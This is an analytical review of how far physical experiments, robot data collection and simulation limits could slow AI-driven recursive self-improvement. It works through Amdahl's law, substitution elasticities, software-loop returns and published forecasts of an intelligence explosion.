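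Experiments so far suggest that simulation can replace many ordinary real examples, but not all. Luo and colleagues describe a system, EmbodiRSI, that built simulations of the places where a robot was working and used them to practise its weak points. With 10 real examples of each subtask, it succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for training with 200 real examples. In another study, researchers replaced half of 200 real examples with synthetic ones from a learned model of touch and vision, and all three robot controllers they tested did worse on average. The synthetic examples were poor training data even though the model had become better at predicting what would happen and at ranking controllers. Simulation is least reliable for contacts and materials that nobody has measured, and a machine looking for new concepts would often be working with those.

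A robot can spend more time on computation than on movement. In tests of GPT-6 Astra on a humanoid robot, the model's reasoning took up about 90% of each run, and one attempt to handle an object took more than an hour. Faster computing would shorten such runs, at least until the robot's speed became the limit.

### Learning on the job

If robots learn while they work, every customer's robot adds to the supply of data. The SOP project sent experience from a fleet of robots to a shared model and reported that performance rose almost in line with the number of robots. But more data of the same kind soon stops helping. A robot that keeps only its successful attempts, for instance, mostly records what it can already do. In 2025, Suvir Mirchandani and colleagues let robots collect more than 100 hours of their own data, and the gains were modest, levelled off, and sometimes reversed.

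Which attempts a robot learns from can matter more than how many. In one comparison in the review, two specialist controllers learned to pick up a cube every time, and each supplied 200 successful examples to train a separate general controller. One general controller succeeded in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 16 of 30. The better set of examples included recoveries from awkward positions in the corners, which the general controller tended to get into on its own.

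Adding robots also brings diminishing returns within a single project. In a system called ENPIRE, AI agents write training code and test it on real robots. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for a pushing task from about five hours to two, but roughly tripled the total robot time, from five robot-hours to 16. The average robot was also busy for less of the time. We would expect this if some rounds of work have to wait for earlier results.

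### Whether the gains compound

Recursive self-improvement would need more than steady learning, because each improvement would have to make the next one easier. Luo and colleagues looked for this in robots. They distinguish a robot that gets better at a task from a system that gets better at improving robots, and they propose a test for the second. Suppose that a robot keeps dropping objects because its scoring program counts a slipping grip as a success, and that an AI editor rewrites the program. The test has two parts:

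1. Give the editor a new set of failures twice, once with its notes from earlier repairs and once without them. Train identical robots with each version of its work. If the notes help, the robots trained with them should do better.
2. Let the editor use its notes to revise itself. The revised editor should produce better robots than it did before the revision, and better ones than an editor that revised itself without the notes.

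Both parts keep the computing power and the number of attempts equal, since otherwise the gain might come from extra practice.

No physical study in the review passes either part. Several systems keep notes on past repairs, and one, PhysEvo, can also alter the tools it uses to diagnose failures. It succeeded in 21 of 25 trials on a real arm, but nobody has compared it with a version whose diagnostic tools stayed fixed. The comparison is easier in software. One program wrote scoring rules for a simulated four-legged robot, with five runs in each condition. Its median score was 0.372 when it could improve its own method of improvement and 0.213 when it could not.

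Physical speed probably does not explain why the robot version of this test is missing. Luo and colleagues estimate that each repetition would take about 1,200 practice attempts. If an attempt and its reset took two minutes, that would be 40 hours of robot time, plus the final evaluation. A single laboratory could therefore begin to test whether gains compound in the physical world, which the review leaves open.

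There are practical reasons to expect improvements to compound more slowly than in software. Researchers can't undo a crushed object or a worn gripper the way they can undo a bad change to a program. Judging results is also harder. When researchers tested 13 vision-language models as judges of robot attempts, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. Better equipment also has to stay useful long enough to save more time than it takes to build and maintain. Suppose an automatic reset station takes 100 robot-hours to build, saves five hours per task, and needs one hour of maintenance per task. It breaks even after 25 tasks, so if the laboratory changes its robots after 20, the station will have taken more time than it saved.

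In one simulated study in the review, an AI agent spent 123 rounds adding and revising a robot's skills. The changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn. It failed partly because its perception system could not represent a relation between objects that the task depended on. Extra rounds did not help without that concept, and physical speed played no part in the failure.

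## Calculations of how far physical experiments limit AI progress

When a project does have to wait for the physical world, a formula from computer engineering gives the most time that faster thinking can save. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. The other parts take as long as before. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

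1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to computers. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, and scientists spend 60 of them thinking and 40 waiting for an experiment. An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the 60 days to about an hour and a half. The cycle then takes 40.06 days, so research goes about 2.5 times faster. Speeding up the thinking by another factor of a thousand would save less than another hour and a half.

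Faster thinking can speed up research by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), where 1 − p is the share of the time that the experiment takes. AI could make research up to ten times faster if experiments took 10% of the time, and up to a hundred times faster if they took 1%. This share varies between fields, so no single figure can describe the embodied bottleneck in all of them. In GPT-5's work on protein mixtures, the reactions took less than 3% of the time, which would allow a 36-fold gain if everything else became instant. In a study that needs three months of planning and analysis and three years of waiting for mice to age, faster thinking could speed up the work by at most 8%.

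### Needing fewer experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but a better scientist also needs fewer experiments. Genewein and colleagues list this among the ways in which AI could offset the rising difficulty of research. Suppose that a discovery takes 20 of the 100-day cycles:

| Change | Cycles | Days per cycle | Total days | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | – |
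| Thinking becomes 1,000 times faster | 20 | 40.06 | 801 | 2.5-fold |
| Better choice of experiments as well | 5 | 40.06 | 200 | 10-fold |
| Simulation replaces three of those five | 2 | 40.06 | 80 | 25-fold |

Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains come from avoiding experiments or making them shorter.

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations and only one is right. A scientist who tests them one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment can instead rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough. A faster computer can't reduce this much below ten, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. To do better, the scientist needs experiments with more than two possible results, or a reason to consider a few of the explanations much more likely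 than the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the right explanation is on the list. If that explanation depends on a concept nobody has formed, it won't be on the list, and some of the experiments will only show that every listed explanation is wrong. The savings are therefore likely to be largest in fields where people already have the right concepts.

### How far simulation can look ahead

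Simulation saves time only if scientists can trust its answer without running the experiment. For some systems this is possible only over short periods. The weather is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, an initial error e₀ grows after t days to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

Suppose the forecast is useful until its error reaches a certain size. If the starting measurements are a thousand times more accurate, the error has to double about ten more times to reach that size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten doublings take 20 days, so the forecast stays useful for about 20 days longer. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days.

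More accurate measurements have to come from instruments, so computing power alone can't supply them. More computing power can let the model follow finer details, but halving the distance between the points of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows 16-fold. A thousand times more computing power therefore makes the grid only about 5.6 times finer.

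The atmosphere is probably less predictable than the two-day rule implies. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to those systems. If so, each improvement in accuracy adds less time than the one before, and useful forecasts might never reach much beyond two or three weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that making the starting measurements ten times more accurate would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days, compared with 6.6 days under the two-day rule.

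Chaos limits forecasts of a system's state on a particular day, but averages often remain predictable. For example, no computer can follow every molecule in a gas for long, yet a simulation can give the pressure accurately. Many experiments measure averages of this kind.

Physicists know the main equations for air and water, so weather is hard to simulate largely because it is chaotic and fine detail takes a lot of computing power. Novel organisms, Genewein and colleagues' other example, are hard to simulate for a different reason. A simulated cell may go wrong because it omits a reaction that no biologist has found, and more computing power won't add it.

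### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Economists have a general measure of how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, called the elasticity of substitution. Let C be the amount of thinking that goes into research and E the amount of experimenting, and let both start at 1. Two simple formulas for the output of research are

1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/E) and √(C × E)

The formula on the left is Amdahl's law for a project that divides its time equally between thinking and experiments. If C rises to 1,000 while E stays at 1, output is 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or just under 2. The square-root formula gives about 32, because in that formula more thinking always increases the output from each experiment.

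The formulas belong to one family, with elasticities of 0.5 and 1. Values in between show how much depends on this number:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | None |

With ten times the thinking, the highest output from the four formulas is less than twice the lowest. With a thousand times the thinking, it is about 16 times the lowest. Data from a period when the balance between the two inputs changed only moderately might therefore fit all four formulas fairly well, yet be little help in predicting the effect of a thousandfold change.

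The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity concerns AI research itself. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how well researchers' labour can replace computing power for experiments at AI companies. Their estimate depended on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. These experiments are run on computers, so even a clear answer would not have settled the question for chemistry or biology.

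The evidence on physical experiments consists mostly of case histories, which support different conclusions. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, computing and DNA sequencing became far cheaper. Stricter safety rules and competition from good existing drugs explain part of the decline, but we would also expect a decline if human trials were the limiting input and computation could not replace them.

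The best example on the other side is protein structures, where computation replaced experiments on a huge scale. By 2022 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold had predicted about 200 million structures, while experimenters had determined just under 200,000 in five decades. But AlphaFold could not have made its predictions without learning from the experimenters' structures. The elasticity may therefore be low while scientists are still collecting the first examples of something and high once a model can generalise from them. If so, it would be lowest where the concepts are newest.

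The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak link" for an input that limits how much all the others can produce. If the elasticity of substitution between inputs is 0.5, an unlimited supply of an input that accounts for 2% of spending raises total output by only about 2%, since 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02. Jones therefore expects the economic effects of AI to take longer than many enthusiasts predict, even if they eventually become very large. His argument covers the whole economy, where physical experiments are one weak link among many.

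### What a "linear slowdown" would mean

Genewein and colleagues write that the abstraction barrier, if it proves critical, would introduce "a physical, linear slowdown" into recursive self-improvement. They might mean that progress would take longer by a constant factor. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, would double every six months if no physical experiments were needed, and that experiments make each doubling take 2.5 times as long, or 15 months. Growth would still be exponential, but after ten years capability would have doubled 8 times instead of 20, a 256-fold increase instead of roughly a millionfold one.

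They might also mean that growth stops being exponential and becomes linear, with the same amount added every year. For this to happen, each round of experiments would have to add a fixed amount however capable the AI had become. A delay is not enough to cause it. Suppose that physical experiments limit a system to ten rounds of improvement a year, and that it starts at a level of 100:

| What each round adds | Level after one year | Level after two years |
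|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 200 | 300 |
| 10% of the current level | 259 | 673 |
| A percentage that starts at 10% and rises in proportion to the level | 613 | A number with more than 100 digits |

The waiting time is the same in every row. The physical delay would not stop the growth in the last row, though something else would.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the same conclusion more generally. Some growth models predict a singularity, meaning that capability becomes infinite by a certain date. Ord proves that this can't happen if the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes, has a minimum above zero. Only a finite number of improvements then fit before any date, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

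He illustrates the importance of generation time with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings by the end of year four. Now suppose that nobody can design, build and test a new generation of chips in less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but every later one takes three months. Growth is then exponential, with computers becoming 16 times faster each year.

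A minimum time for physical steps therefore rules out a singularity, but it need not make progress slow. The length of the minimum matters more than its existence, since no real process goes on to infinity anyway. If a new generation of chips always took at least two years, no later doubling would be faster than the first, however fast Solomonoff's researchers thought.

AI progress would not have to be slow either if it were limited to the rate of empirical science, which has itself produced exponential growth. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or more than 30 billion-fold in total, and engineers had to build and test every improvement. They also cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the pace now requires about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

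If the effective computing power available to run AI researchers grows tenfold a year, their number could increase 18-fold in a little over a year. But Genewein and colleagues point out that this covers only the cognitive part of research. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments determines how much 18 times as many researchers could achieve with the same number of experiments.

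### Loops that run on software

Better hardware, where the embodied bottleneck applies most directly, accounts for a fairly small part of recent AI progress. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending on chips, and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Multiplied together, they give 11.25. If chips stopped improving, the total would fall to 7.5, and if spending also stopped growing, it would fall to 3. Measured in doublings, better chips contribute only about a sixth of the growth. Higher spending also depends on the physical world, because it requires building factories and power stations, but building more of a known design doesn't require new concepts.

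Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software for this reason in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They point out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

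Whether the software loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the algorithms 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient. Once AI does all the research, the same computers can then run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers. This is more than the doubling that produced the improvement, so the next improvement comes sooner. If r is 0.7, the number of AI researchers grows only about 1.6-fold, and progress slows.

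Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in this range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

The condition that no other bottleneck appears is a strong one. Chan and colleagues discuss diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that inherently take time. They say they have no direct evidence of how much these processes would slow progress. The most important one appears to be training large models, which can take three months or more. If a year's progress at today's rate took five weeks, about two and a half years' worth of progress would happen during a three-month training run, and the model's design would be badly out of date by the end. Developers could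 improve existing models instead of training new ones, or find ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much either would help. None of these delays comes from testing a concept against the physical world.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that r is 1, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort. Each point must therefore increase research effort by about 15%, since ln 2 / 4.5 is roughly 0.15.

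The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Over roughly the same period, engineers' productivity gain from AI rose from about nothing to fourfold, according to Anthropic's staff. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is increasing.

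The comparison depends heavily on r, which has nothing to do with laboratories. If r were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the loop would already be just strong enough.

Forecasters have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that effective computing power would be growing three times faster by 2029. The experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the forecasters gave 8%. The question combined chips, spending and algorithms, so the answers don't isolate the effect of physical experiments.

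### Where software still depends on the physical world

Software research might run into a physical limit indirectly if better algorithms need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, so C is 100. Making the algorithms a hundred times better leaves C at 100 until somebody builds more computers. There is some evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large models most. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found such improvements because they were building ever larger models, and might find other kinds if the supply of computers stopped growing.

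Hardware and software could also help each other improve. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues analysed networks of such loops in 2026. As a simple example, suppose each technology improves 1.5 times as fast when its own quality doubles, and 1.4 times as fast when the other's quality doubles. Neither can keep accelerating alone, because doubling the quality has to at least double the speed of improvement. Doubling the quality of both makes each improve 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times as fast, so together they accelerate. If slow physical tests reduced the 1.4 to 1.2, the product would be 1.8 and the acceleration would fade. In models of this kind, a modest physical delay can therefore prevent an explosion.

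According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors found that automating both kinds of research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Nobody has data on which tasks those would be.

Even if the software loop accelerates, progress may be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely that AI will first improve rapidly at narrow tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as programming, mathematics and improving algorithms. Chan and colleagues say that in biology AI may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. The embodied bottleneck would then greatly slow AI's progress in biology but have little effect on its progress in programming.

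### Forecasts for science and industry

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things limit progress. These limits include the speed of the outside world, shortages of data, and systems too complex to predict. He still expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

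By Amdahl's law, if experiments take 40% of research time and thinking becomes instant, a tenfold gain requires avoiding three out of every four experiments or cutting the time they take by three quarters. The same is true of fitting thirty years of progress into three. Fitting thirty years into three months is a 120-fold gain, so AI would have to avoid 47 of every 48 experiments. Amodei's figure seems possible for some parts of biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse's fastest forecast seems possible only in fields where experiments are already quick or simulations already good.

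Amodei is optimistic because he thinks that a small number of discoveries produce most of the progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. His example is CRISPR. Biologists had known of the natural system in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If they spent much of that time waiting for an idea, faster thinking could have shortened the delay. But they also spent part of it on experiments to find out what the natural system does.

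Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the effects of AI to take decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to gather experience on real roads slowly because mistakes could kill people. Factories took nearly 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and the way people worked. These delays come mostly from organisations and safety requirements. People could in principle change those faster than they can change the growth rate of a cell, but the history suggests that they often don't.

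Experiments also limit progress less if AI can build more laboratories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could first increase physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots would then build more robots and factories. With roughly current technology, their number might double about once a year, which would multiply it by about a thousand in ten years. Later technologies might reduce the doubling time to weeks or days.

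In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, this would matter more than additional thinking. With C at 1,000 and E at 1, output is about 2, and raising E to 10 increases it to almost 20. The estimate of one doubling a year is very uncertain because it assumes that robots can do nearly all the work that people do in mines, factories and power stations. Goldberg's doubts about robots' dexterity also apply here.

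Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, create supply chains for special materials and comply with regulations. More robots would help with the supply chains but would not shorten a study of ageing in mice. To shorten one, AI would have to find a measurement in young mice that predicts their lifespan, and scientists would need at least one full-length study to check the prediction.
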